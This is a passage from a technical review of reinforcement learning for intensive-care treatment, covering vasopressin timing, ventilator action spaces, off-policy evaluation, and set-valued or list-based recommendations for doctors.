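Scores from different lists would not be directly comparable even if they were calculated perfectly. Suppose two systems both recommend 0.12 for the same patient. The ten-bin version matches this to records of patients who got between 0.10 and 0.15. The three-bin version matches it to records of everyone who got up to 0.167, including patients who got 0.03, many of whom were probably not very sick. The three-bin recommendation would then look safer, although the dose is the same.

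Sun and Tang faced the same problem with time steps. They point out that policies with different steps are in effect scored on different test sets, so they translate every policy's actions into a common format. If a policy chooses a dose every four hours and the test records are hourly, they repeat the choice four times. If the policy's steps are shorter than those in the records, they add up the doses from the shorter steps and pick the dose level that overlaps most with the total. A similar approach would work for Zou and colleagues, who could score all their systems on the ten-bin records and count each continuous dose as the bin it falls in. Five-bin recommendations need a separate rule, because the midpoint of the bin from 0.1 to 0.2 lies on the boundary between two of the ten bins. Splitting the probability evenly between those two bins would be reasonable. Unlike Zou and colleagues,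 Sun and Tang also report how many patients' worth of information each estimate carries.

A common test set still wouldn't settle whether doctors treated sicker patients differently in ways the records don't show. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied a check that medical statisticians often use. It gives each patient a weight of one divided by the probability of the treatment they received. If the records contain everything that guided the doctors, and the probabilities are right, groups who got different treatments should have similar average blood pressure, age and so on after weighting.

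Spear and colleagues ran the check on the AI Clinician's setup, with its 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, and again with only the five fluid levels. Stays lasted up to 18 steps. The spread of the weighted averages became very unequal between treatment sequences by the fourth step with 25 actions, and by the fifth step with five actions. Spear and colleagues conclude that either these studies have a high risk of bias or the check is too noisy over so many decisions, and that nobody can call the studies statistically robust in either case.

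### Vasopressin: a list of two options

The simplest discrete case is a choice between two actions. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as the OVISS study, examines only when to start vasopressin in patients already on norepinephrine. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the system advises whether to start it. The researchers developed the system on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on another 628 from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other hospitals.

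Two options suit this decision well. Hospitals often give vasopressin at a fixed rate, so two options lose little precision, and doctors already think in terms of when to start it. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a review, reports that guidelines recommend adding vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute. But the rule doesn't help with doses or with weaning patients off the drugs.

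In the 227 outside hospitals, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The rule would also have started it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 instead of 0.37. The rule scored 31 points higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling (95% interval 15 to 52). Patients whose treatment matched the rule in a given hour had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91).

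This is more convincing than Zou and colleagues' comparison, since the researchers tested the rule at hospitals that had no part in its development and adjusted for recorded differences between patients. But the result is still fragile. On the 628 California patients, the estimated gain was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, or when they weighted every part of the reward equally. In 2,362 patients, doctors started vasopressin and the rule also recommended starting it, but the hour matched in only 14% of these patients.

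Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated an E-value, which shows how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole association. Because death was common, they could approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio, √0.81 = 0.9. Inverting it gives RR = 1.11, and then

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} = 1.46$$

A factor that made following the rule and surviving each 1.46 times as likely could therefore account for the result. The same formula gives 1.27 for the weaker end of the interval, so a factor of that size would be enough to make the result inconclusive. Prompt antibiotics are a plausible candidate, because an attentive team might give them quickly and also start vasopressin early. The system had no data on the timing of antibiotics.

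Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) also object, in *ABC'S of AI*, that small hourly rewards can add up until they outweigh the penalty for death. As Zou and colleagues describe the reward, 60 hours alive earns 60 points, three times the penalty for death. Murray and colleagues also argue that the simple rules OVISS used for comparison were too easy to beat. One set the norepinephrine threshold at 0.7, well above the guideline range, and they suggest 0.25 instead. Finally, randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs have found at most a small effect on deaths, with a pooled risk ratio of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). Timing might matter more than whether patients get the drug at all, but a large benefit would be surprising.

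OVISS is therefore good evidence that a short list is easy to understand, but it also shows that a policy with only two options can still be hard to evaluate from old records.

### Ventilators: 26,880 combinations

A ventilator has more settings than anyone could reduce to two options. IntelliLung covers six:

- the control mode, which determines whether the machine delivers a set volume or a set pressure
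- the breathing rate
- the tidal volume, or size of each breath
- the driving pressure, which pushes air in
- PEEP, the pressure that remains in the lungs after breathing out
- the percentage of oxygen

Clinicians divided each numerical setting into four to nine bins. Adding a "not in use" bin for tidal volume and another for driving pressure gives 2 × 7 × 10 × 8 × 6 × 4 = 26,880 combinations.

Leaving out settings is one way to shorten the list of actions. *medR* (2026) uses 18 ventilator actions, combining two levels of PEEP, three of oxygen and three of tidal volume. Yousuf and colleagues kept all six settings but allowed only the combinations that appeared in their records, which cover 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation. That left 1,870 combinations, about 7% of the total.

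Many of the 26,880 combinations never made sense, because doctors set the tidal volume in one ventilator mode and the driving pressure in the other. Counting only the setting that each mode uses gives (9 + 7) × 7 × 6 × 4 = 2,688 combinations. If Yousuf and colleagues counted their 1,870 this way, the records contain about 70% of the possible combinations, and the restriction removes far less than it seems to.

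The restriction stops the system from recommending combinations for which it has no evidence. Yousuf and colleagues argue that it also removes unsafe combinations, because clinicians avoid them. This is partly true, since doctors have good reason to avoid combining very small breaths with little oxygen, which could starve a patient of oxygen. But a combination might also be missing from the data because it is unfamiliar, and one that suits a patient with healthy lungs remains available for a patient with badly damaged ones. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that the system may still recommend unsafe actions if they appear in the data. A stricter rule would allow only combinations that doctors had used several times in similar patients, much as the AI Clinician's designers tried to do for each of its states.

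### Adding up separate scores

The records average about 670 hours for each of the 1,870 combinations, but some combinations will have only a few hours. The discrete version of IntelliLung therefore uses the factored Q-function described earlier, which scores each setting separately and here adds the scores. This lets it use evidence from common combinations to judge rare ones that share some of their settings.

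The network needs at most 2 + 7 + 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 = 37 outputs. The program adds up the six relevant scores for each of the 1,870 combinations and recommends the combination with the highest total.

Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. They prove that the sum is exact if the problem separates into parts, one for each treatment. Each treatment must affect only its own part of the patient's condition, the reward must be the sum of the rewards for the parts, and the policy's choice of each treatment must depend only on that treatment's part. This holds even if nobody knows what the parts are. The sum can also be exact when these conditions fail, but there is no general way to check this from records.

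The sum can still be useful when it isn't exact. In a simulator of sepsis with three treatments, each on or off, Tang and colleagues compared the factored method with one that scored all eight combinations separately. When treatments in the records were chosen at random, the factored method did better with fewer than about 5,000 simulated patients. With more patients, scoring each combination separately eventually did better, because extra data reduces random error but can't correct the error from an inexact sum.

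On real sepsis records with the usual 25 combinations, the unfactored system almost never recommended more than 500 millilitres of fluid in four hours. Doctors give such amounts to very sick patients, and the factored system recommended them more often. The factored system's estimated value was 91.6, with a standard error of 2.1, compared with 90.3 for the doctors, so there is no clear evidence that it would do better than the doctors.

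Tang and colleagues argue that the approach suits treatments that work in different ways or reinforce each other, and warn against it when a combination has the opposite effect to its parts. Ventilator settings are a difficult case because the air a patient gets per minute is the breathing rate multiplied by the tidal volume. Suppose a patient needs 100 millilitres per kilogram per minute. Either twenty breaths of 5 millilitres per kilogram or ten breaths of 10 would provide it. Ten breaths of 5 would be too little, and twenty breaths of 10 would be twice what the patient needs. If the two good combinations are worth 10 and the bad ones 0, and the records contain all four equally often, the best-fitting sum of a score for rate and a score for volume is 5 for every combination. The system then can't tell the good settings from the bad ones. More data won't help, and neither will limiting the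 list to observed combinations, since all four are in the records.

As a remedy, Tang and colleagues suggest adding a term for known interactions. For example, a designer could score rate and tidal volume jointly, which would take 7 × 10 = 70 outputs instead of 7 + 10 = 17, and leave the other settings separate.

### Leaving the numbers continuous

A hybrid action space avoids the combinations by keeping the control mode as a choice between two options and leaving the other settings continuous. Yousuf and colleagues adapted two offline RL methods to use this kind of action space.

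HybridIQL learns by imitating the recorded decisions, with more weight on those that turned out better than expected. It adjusts the policy to increase

$$e^{\beta A(s,a)}\left[\log \pi_{\text{mode}}(a_{\text{mode}} \mid s) + \log \pi_{\text{numbers}}(a_{\text{numbers}} \mid s)\right]$$

where *A* is how much better the doctor's action was than the average for that state, and β sets how strongly this matters. The two logarithms are all that it takes to combine a discrete choice with continuous ones. HybridEDAC searches more freely for settings with high Q-values. It trains several estimates of each Q-value and uses the lowest, which discourages it from choosing settings on which the estimates disagree.

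Hybrid actions have weaknesses too. In Yousuf and colleagues' code for HybridIQL, the system chooses the mode and each number independently based on the patient's state, drawing each number from a single bell curve. As in the robot experiments, this can blend two good plans, such as large, slow breaths and small, fast ones, into a bad one. A list of whole combinations can keep the two plans separate.

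Yousuf and colleagues compared the systems on estimated value and on coverage, which measures how closely a policy's recommendations resemble the records. The value combines the number of days without a ventilator with a score for keeping oxygen, blood pressure and other readings in safe ranges.

| Policy | Numerical settings | Estimated value | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | −8.83 | – |
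| HybridIQL | Continuous | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| FactoredCQL | Bins | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| HybridEDAC | Continuous | −3.02 | −38.13 |

FactoredCQL, the binned system, falls between the two hybrids on both measures, so the table doesn't show a general advantage for either type. HybridEDAC, which uses no bins, strayed further from the records than FactoredCQL did, while HybridIQL stays close to them because it learns by imitation. The learning method evidently matters at least as much as whether the settings are discrete.

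The estimated values are also hard to trust. They come from fitted Q-evaluation, this time with a separate model, but Yousuf and colleagues warn that the method can overestimate the value of policies that differ greatly from the records. The further a policy was from the records, the higher its estimated value, as would happen if overestimation caused the ranking.

### Turning a bin back into a setting

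A ventilator needs an exact number, so someone or something has to convert a recommended bin into one. Yousuf and colleagues measured the effect of this conversion by replacing each of HybridIQL's continuous recommendations with its bin, then turning the bins back into numbers in several ways.

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| No binning | −0.38 |
| Most common value in the bin (the mode) | −35.99 |
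| Random values centred on the mode | −262.21 |
| Mean of the bin | −618.84 |
| Random value from anywhere in the bin | −2452.91 |

To get the coverage score, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. Its input was a patient's state together with the ventilator settings. For each pair, the network gives a probability density *p*, which is high if it can reproduce the pair accurately, as it usually can for pairs like those in the records. The score averages the logarithm of this density over the recorded states, using the settings that the policy π would choose:

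$$d^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log p\,(s,\pi(s))\right]$$

The logarithm makes the numbers easy to misread. For a bell curve, the logarithm falls with the square of the distance from the expected value. A setting 10 standard deviations away lowers it by 50, and one 70 standard deviations away lowers it by 2,450. Many of the bins are only 1 millilitre per kilogram or 5 breaths per minute wide, so for a random value from the right bin to be 70 standard deviations from what doctors do, the standard deviations must be very small. That makes sense, because they reflect how accurately the network can reproduce a setting it has just been given, rather than how much doctors vary. A few extreme values could also dominate the average. The top PEEP bin runs from 20 to 50, so a random value from it could be far higher than almost any doctor would use.

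The scores are good evidence that converting bins to exact settings produces numbers unlike those in the records, and that the method of conversion matters. The mode probably does best because doctors tend to use a few standard settings. But the scores don't show that patients would be worse off. A tidal volume of 6.3 instead of 6.0 might lower coverage a lot and make no clinical difference. Yousuf and colleagues tried to estimate the effect on outcomes with fitted Q-evaluation, but for every method except the mode, the values were far too high or didn't converge, so they couldn't compare the methods.

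The −2452.91 figure is also a poor guide to what doctors would do with a recommended bin, because they would consider the patient's condition rather than choose at random. Guidelines for severe lung failure already give ranges for PEEP and oxygen. Yousuf and colleagues accept this, but worry that showing a bin could still steer doctors towards a poor choice within it, though they didn't test this with doctors.

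The experiment binned the recommendations of HybridIQL, which had learned with continuous settings, so it doesn't compare learning with bins to learning with continuous settings either. FactoredCQL, which learned with bins and then used the mode, scored −28.53, somewhat better than HybridIQL's −35.99 after binning.

The IntelliLung and norepinephrine studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different standards. Zou and colleagues favour the ten-bin norepinephrine system because it had the highest estimated reward, even though it often disagreed with doctors. Yousuf and colleagues favour HybridIQL because it stayed closest to doctors, even though it had the lowest estimated value of their three systems. The ten-bin system would probably do badly by Yousuf and colleagues' standard, and FactoredCQL would beat HybridIQL by Zou and colleagues' standard. Researchers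 can use old records to identify recommendations that lack support, but not to learn which departures from usual practice would help patients.

### Tests in hospitals

Trials of early vasopressin are under way, although they don't test the OVISS rule. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes one, called VASSPR, in which hospitals switch between two policies in random order. Doctors start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute under one policy, and 0.4 under the other. They can depart from the policy when they think a patient needs it. According to BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, the trial has 2,050 patients and was due to finish collecting its main data in July 2026. No results seem to be public yet. If starting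 at 0.1 is better, that would support the general direction of the OVISS advice, but a fixed threshold might do just as well as RL.

A smaller trial at the Cleveland Clinic is closer to a test of advisory software. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a pilot with about 300 patients. Software in the hospital's record system randomly assigns each patient to early or standard vasopressin. The pilot mainly tests whether this produces two groups that start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. Researchers could use the same design to compare an RL system's advice with usual care, or binned advice with continuous advice.

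IntelliLung has been used with patients. Huhle, Koch and colleagues describe the working system in a demonstration abstract, also titled *IntelliLung*. It uses the hybrid approach to recommend a mode and adjustments to the other settings from hourly data, and clinicians accept or reject each suggestion. The designers evidently didn't think the system needed bins to remain advisory.

Clinical Trials Finder's *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit* lists the hospital study as observational, with 530 patients and a start date of May 2025. By August 2025, the lead hospital was recruiting patients and others were completing their approvals, according to CORDIS's *Intelligent Lung Support for Mechanically Ventilated Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*, a progress report to the EU. The study apparently has no published results yet. The registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, last updated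 in April 2026, gives December 2027 as the expected date of the last patient visit.

Even when results arrive, they may not show whether the advice helps. The study's only primary outcome is the share of the system's running time during which the staff's settings match the system's. This measure of concordance can't distinguish good advice from advice that staff accept uncritically, or from advice that mostly repeats what they would have done anyway. It also depends on how a match is defined. If staff set a tidal volume of 6.0 and the system recommends 6.2, an exact comparison would count this as a disagreement, but both values fall in the same IntelliLung bin and would count as a match there.

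## Letting a person choose among several good actions

IntelliLung gives hospital staff one suggestion to accept or reject. A set-valued policy lets them choose among all the actions that the system rates as best or nearly best. Milani Fard and Pineau, who proposed such policies, found them by an exhaustive search that requires a complete model of how patients respond to treatment. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) shows how a program can learn them from experience instead, and tests the method on sepsis records.

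These methods offer several actions because the reward omits some things that matter to doctors and patients. Designers often reward only survival because it is easy to measure. But two doses may give the same chance of survival although one has worse side effects, or a patient may prefer the less invasive of two treatments. A system that recommends only the top action chooses between such options based on tiny differences in Q-value. Listing the options lets the doctor and patient choose.

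Ordinary RL won't produce a list of good actions by itself. If a program could pick sets of actions and its score depended on the worst action in each set, it would always pick sets of one, since dropping the worse actions can only raise the score. The designer therefore has to decide how much reward to give up to offer the person a choice.

### How close is close enough

Tang and colleagues judge a set-valued policy by its worst case. They assume that the person always picks the worst action on offer, now and at every later decision:

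$$V^{\pi}(s) = \min_{a \in \pi(s)} Q^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

Here π(s) is the set of actions offered in state *s*. The policy is ζ-optimal if, in every state,

$$V^{\pi}(s) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^{*}(s)$$

where V* is the value of always acting optimally. With ζ = 0.05, even the unluckiest series of choices keeps 95% of the best achievable value. Tang and colleagues prefer a percentage to a fixed margin because a fixed margin is harsher on sick patients. Giving up 0.4 costs 5% when the best achievable value is 8, but 20% when it is 2. The percentage only makes sense if values are never negative.

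It doesn't work to build the list by keeping every action whose optimal Q-value is within 5% of the best, because an optimal Q-value assumes that the person takes the action once and acts optimally afterwards. Someone who picks the third-best dose now may well pick it again in four hours.

The five norepinephrine doses from the earlier example show how much this matters. As before, the discount factor is 0.9 and the highest possible total is 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the patient's condition never changes, so a given dose always earns the same reward.

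| Dose | Reward at each decision | Optimal Q-value | Value if the doctor always gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | 7.9 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 5 |
| 0.45 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 0 |

Five percent below 8 is 7.6, so the list contains 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. The dose of 0.35 looks only 4% worse than the best, but a doctor who gives it every time ends up with 5 instead of 8, a loss of 38%.

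There is a simple limit on this kind of loss. Suppose the optimal Q-value of every offered action is within ε of the best in that state, and let *D* be the largest total loss from any state and any series of choices. The argument about missing doses carries over, with ε in place of Lw/2. So D ≤ ε + γD, which gives

$$D \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

In the table, the largest gap on the list is 0.3, so the bound is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. A doctor who always gives 0.35 loses exactly that much, so no tighter bound can hold in general.

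Sepsis systems often use a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the multiplier 100. To keep the total loss below 5 points on a scale where survival is worth 100, ε would have to be below 0.05 points. Counting only the 18 four-hour decisions in a 72-hour record lowers the multiplier to about 16.5 and allows an ε of 0.3, but Q-values estimated from hospital records are not nearly that accurate.

### Learning lists that allow for later choices

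Tang and colleagues' solution, which they call near-greedy, is to offer an action only if

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^{*}(s)$$

The left-hand side already allows for bad choices later on, so the list in one state depends on the lists in the states that follow. The program first estimates V* with ordinary Q-learning. It then sets all the new Q-values to zero and repeats three steps for each transition from a state *s* to a state *s′*:

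1. Make a provisional list for *s′* of the actions whose current Q-value is at least (1 − ζ)V*(s′).
2. Take the lowest Q-value on that list or, if the list is empty, the highest Q-value of any action.
3. Multiply this by γ, add the reward, and move Q(s,a) a little way towards the result.

Suppose the doctor in the example makes only six decisions, with no reward afterwards. Working backwards from the last one, the near-greedy rule offers both 0.15 and 0.25 at the first and fourth decisions and only 0.25 at the other four. The worst series of choices loses 4.6%. A list built from optimal Q-values would offer 0.15 at each of the first four decisions, and a doctor who took it every time would lose 9.2%. In effect, the 5% limits the total loss over the whole stay, and the rule offers alternatives only when they would stay within that limit.

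Tang and colleagues prove that exactly one near-greedy policy exists, and that the program will find it, under two main conditions: rewards are never negative, and no state can recur. The program must also keep trying every action in every state, as in ordinary Q-learning. The proof works backwards from the end. If all later lists keep at least 1 − ζ of the best value, the optimal action also passes the test now, so the list is never empty.

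Without the second condition, the rule may have no solution. This happens with the unchanging patient if the decisions never end. When the list contains only 0.25, the dose of 0.15 is worth 7.9, which is above the threshold of 7.6, so it belongs on the list. But once it is on the list, the worst case is a doctor who always picks it, which lowers its value to 7, so it has to come off again. Tang and colleagues suggest adding something like a visit number to the state, so that a patient never returns to the same state.

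In simulations of a game in which a character crosses a frozen lake without falling through the ice, the method found several routes to the goal on an eight-by-eight grid and stayed within the margin. Lists based on optimal Q-values exceeded the margin when ζ was below 0.04. A more cautious rule, which assumes that later choices always use up the full margin, never found any alternatives. In simulations where states could recur, the near-greedy method was stable for small margins but often failed to settle when ζ or γ was large.

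### Near-equivalent treatments for sepsis

For the sepsis test, Tang and colleagues used records of 20,940 patients, with the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 dose combinations. On a critical-care doctor's advice, they replaced the quantile bins for fluids with levels much closer to the amounts doctors order: none, under 500 millilitres, 500 millilitres to a litre, one to two litres, and more than two litres. In each state, the system could normally offer only combinations that appeared at least five times in the training records.

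With ζ = 0.05, the set-valued policy listed more than one treatment in half the states. On a scale from −100 to +100, the doctors scored 73.1. Under one method of off-policy evaluation, the best single treatment scored 91.6 and the set-valued policy scored 84.3, which is 8% lower. Under a second method, they scored 92.2 and 89.7, a difference of 3%.

These figures come from an evaluation that spread 99% of the probability over the listed treatments, which represents a doctor who picks from the list more or less at random. A doctor who kept picking the worst one could lose more, but the evaluation didn't test this. The proof doesn't cover this application either, because patients can return to an earlier state and a death scores −100, so the 5% margin is only a target.

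Most of the lists made clinical sense. They tended to group similar volumes of fluid, or similar vasopressor doses with a little fluid. When near-equivalent doses are next to each other, a system could show a range instead of a list. For the drug with a rounded peak in the earlier example, any dose within 0.1 of the best one loses at most 0.02 at a single decision. Tang and colleagues' method needs a finite set of actions, but near-equivalence also applies to continuous doses.

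Strangely, the system often rated very high doses of both treatments as nearly equivalent to no treatment. The doctor on the team thought that patients who get such doses may be so ill that doing everything and doing nothing lead to similar outcomes. Scarce records could also explain the result. Either way, a list containing both options would be little help to a doctor. The system also offered fewer options for sicker patients than for healthier ones, probably because treatment matters more to their survival.

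### When the Q-values are wrong

So far the example has assumed correct Q-values. If each estimate can be off by up to η, an action that seems to be within ε of the best may really be ε + 2η below it, because the system may overrate that action and underrate the best one. The bound becomes

$$D \le \frac{\varepsilon + 2\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose only a few patients got 0.45 and they happened to do well, so its estimate is 7.8 instead of 7.2. Doctors gave 0.25 mostly to sicker patients, so its estimate is 7.4 instead of 8.0. The highest estimate is now 7.9, for 0.15, and a margin of 0.4 gives a list of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.45. This list includes the worst dose, 0.45, and leaves out the best, 0.25. With errors of 0.6, the bound is 16, which guarantees nothing because nobody can lose more than 10 on this scale.

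In this case a single recommendation would have been safer, because the system would have named 0.15, which is nearly ideal. An overrated action becomes the single recommendation only if its estimate is the highest, but it can get on a list if its estimate is close to the highest. The list is better when the overrated action ranks first. If the estimate for 0.45 had been 8.1, a single-answer system would have recommended only 0.45, while the list would also have shown 0.15.

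Errors like this seem to occur in practice. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) had clinicians compare the patient histories that a sepsis model predicted with what happened in hospital. The model recommended high vasopressor doses, possibly because of small samples, and predicted that patients would go home without first coming off the drugs. A list built from that model's Q-values would have the same faults.

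### A game in which players could not leave the list

In the wildfire experiment by Straitouri and colleagues, real people chose from the lists, and the researchers used their results to set the length of the lists. The game's forest is a grid of 100 tiles. Each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and fire may spread from the others to healthy neighbours, more easily where the trees are dense. A fire left alone dies after three turns, and burnt tiles can't catch fire again.

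A neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games gives each burning tile a Q-value. The system rescales these values to run from 0 to 1 and lets the player choose tile *a* if

$$\tilde{q}(s,a) + W \ge \tilde{q}(s,a_{\text{best}}) - c$$

where *c* sets the length of the list and *W* is a small random boost, typically about 0.01. The best tile is always available. At c = 0 the player can usually do only what the network would do, and at c = 1 the player can choose any burning tile.

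Nobody knows in advance how people will use the lists, so the researchers designed a way to find the best *c* by trial and error. The random boost makes the average score change smoothly with *c*, so a result for one value helps predict the results for nearby values. The search splits the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and tests the midpoint of each. It drops any interval that does clearly worse than the best one, halves the rest and tests the new intervals with more games. The two ends of the range roughly correspond to the network acting alone and the person acting alone, so the best setting should do at least as well on average as either.

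After a tutorial and a comprehension test, each of the 1,600 players played ten games, for a total of 16,000, or about 400 at each value of *c*. Players did best with *c* around 0.1. The main score counts the tiles that catch fire, so these players' gain of 29.65% over unaided players means they lost roughly 30% fewer tiles. Their gain over the network was 2.31%, or about 2% fewer tiles lost.

Most of the improvement came from the network. Going by the two percentages, the network alone lost about 28% fewer tiles than unaided players, so letting people choose added only about two percentage points. That gain was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the researchers picked the best range of *c* after seeing the results, which probably makes it look slightly larger than it is. Even a small gain is notable, though, because the players were much worse than the network.

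The tuning would be hard to repeat in a hospital. Straitouri and colleagues tested their search on the study's results, and the run they illustrate had a budget of 30,000 games, almost twice as many as people played. In intensive care, each game would correspond to a patient, and some patients would be treated from a list that was too short or too long. The system also uses the same *c* in every state, although a doctor might need much more freedom with an unusual patient than with a typical one.

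### Binding and optional lists

No group of players could see the system's list and still choose any tile, so the game doesn't show whether blocking the other tiles was necessary. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested this directly on a simpler task in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. They had 2,751 people identify what was in a picture with the help of a short list of possible labels. People who had to choose from the list were more accurate than people who were encouraged to do so but could give any answer.

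The lists came from conformal prediction, a method that controls how often a list leaves out the right answer. The designers use pictures with known labels to find the score that the right label reaches in, say, 95% of them. For each new picture, they then offer every label that reaches this score. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, an earlier paper from 2022, explains that a shorter list makes the choice easier but is more likely to omit the right answer. If the right answer is missing and the person must choose from the list, they are certain to be wrong.

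Whether a binding list is better depends on how well people know when to leave an optional one. Suppose the right label is on the list for 950 of 1,000 pictures. If people with an optional list wrongly leave it 40 times and correctly leave it 20 times, a binding list would result in 20 fewer errors. If experts wrongly leave it only 10 times and correctly leave it 40 times, a binding list would result in 30 more errors.

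Doctors may well be closer to the second case, because they can examine the patient and talk to the family and the model can't. In the 2026 sepsis experiment, unaided physicians chose better treatments than the model did, so a binding list would have ruled out many of their good plans. In the wildfire game, the network had the same information and goal as the players and was far better at the game. The main reasons to give doctors a choice, their private information and the side effects they must weigh, didn't apply to the players. Experts might therefore gain more than the players did from choosing within a list, but they might also lose more from a blocked option.

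Medicine also lacks the known correct answers that conformal prediction requires. People can label a picture correctly, but nobody knows how a past patient would have responded to a different dose, so designers can't calibrate a list of doses to include the best one 95% of the time.

An optional list avoids these dangers, and *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports evidence that people make good use of such lists. It also points out that comparing binding with optional lists doesn't show whether either is better than no help. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use an optional list is "underdefined", particularly for experts who know things that the model doesn't. This may partly explain why some physicians found it frustrating to see several conflicting options.

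Claim 4, that a list leaves authority with the person, depends on whether the list is binding or optional. A binding list lets people choose only between actions that differ little by the model's estimates. That is enough for a doctor who wants to avoid a side effect, but not for one who thinks the model is wrong about the patient. An optional list lets the doctor overrule the model, but the guaranteed limit on losses, ε/(1 − γ), then no longer applies, because it covers only the actions on the list. In intensive care, losing this guarantee matters little, since it depends on Q-values that nobody can check.

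### Offering different strategies

Lists of near-equivalent actions often contain minor variations on the same treatment. In *Identifying Distinct, Effective Treatments for Acute Hypotension with SODA-RL*, Futoma, Masood and Doshi-Velez (2020) looked instead for whole strategies that differ from one another, such as relying mainly on fluids or mainly on vasopressors. They argue that researchers often can't identify the best treatment from hospital records, so showing doctors several plausible ones is more honest.

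One study used 10,142 intensive-care stays with low blood pressure and 20 possible actions for each hour, which combined four levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. Its program learns four policies at once. Each policy is trained to stay close to what doctors do and to differ from the other three. A filter allows a treatment only if doctors gave it to more than a set share (3% in the main results) of the 100 most similar patients.

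The main version produced three policies that the researchers could evaluate with reasonable confidence. Their average estimated value was 35.4, slightly below the doctors' 37.9, and the estimates were about as informative as data from 220 patients. Without the filter, two policies remained, with an average value of 41.7, but they gave weight to rarely used treatments about 29,000 times, so the higher score is poor evidence that those treatments work.

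SODA-RL doesn't use the reward while learning. The researchers apply it only afterwards, to check the policies, so the program is better at sorting existing practice into distinct styles than at finding improvements. Its filter can also be permissive. For one 79-year-old patient, 14 of the 20 treatments passed. One policy favoured a low dose of vasopressor for this patient, another a medium dose, and the third spread its recommendations over several treatments.

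The estimates also assume that the doctor follows one policy throughout. A doctor who follows the first policy for one hour and the second for the next is using a mixture that nobody has evaluated. Tang and colleagues' worst-case calculation allows for switching, but it produces shorter lists.

### Giving advice only where doctors disagree

Another way to reduce the number of choices is to make fewer recommendations. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) look for decision points, which are moments when doctors treat similar patients differently. At other times, the system follows usual practice.

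The initial dataset had 102,844 hourly records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The four possible actions were no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, and both.

1. A program learns which measurements best predict the doctors' choices, and uses them to measure how similar two patients are.
2. An action counts as available if at least 20 very similar patients received it. A moment with two or more available actions is a decision point.
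3. A clustering algorithm groups the decision points into regions. It splits a region if patients who got different treatments there also had clearly different measurements.
4. The program works out the best action for each region from what happened to patients afterwards.

This left 19 regions in which more than one treatment had been common enough to compare. The whole policy fits in one chart, so a doctor can check every recommendation. This is stronger vetting than checking a list of doses, because the doctor also checks the rule that matches actions to patients (claim 2). An earlier version, *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021), had 33 regions, and Zhang and colleagues changed the method after feedback from clinicians.

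Fewer decisions also make evaluation easier. The estimates for the learned policies were based on the equivalent of 705 to 785 patients, out of a possible 1,000 or so. All three policies, each trained with a different reward, scored better than the doctors. These estimates are much more reliable than ones based on a few dozen patients, though they don't prove that the policies are better.

The inspection revealed recommendations that no summary score would have shown. In one region with borderline blood pressure and otherwise reassuring measurements, two of the policies advised no treatment where doctors often gave vasopressors, which the researchers thought might be reasonable. In two other regions, the system recommended both fluids and vasopressors although the patients had already received large doses. For the patients with the lowest blood pressure, two policies recommended doing nothing.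 The likely reason, as with Tang and colleagues' lists, is that many of these patients died whatever the doctors did.

The method also has to avoid loops, which caused trouble for set-valued policies too. If patients can leave a region and soon return, the program may calculate that it can postpone death indefinitely by keeping them there. Zhang and colleagues split any region where such quick returns were too common.

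A more fundamental problem is that doctors may treat patients differently for good reasons that the records don't show. These unrecorded reasons bias the comparison of treatments, as in other studies of old records, and here they can also create a decision point where doctors didn't really disagree. Zhang and colleagues read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the system's advice. The notes contained general plans, such as weaning the patient off vasopressors as tolerated, but no reasons for the specific choices.

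## Insulin: doses recommended to people and doses delivered by pumps

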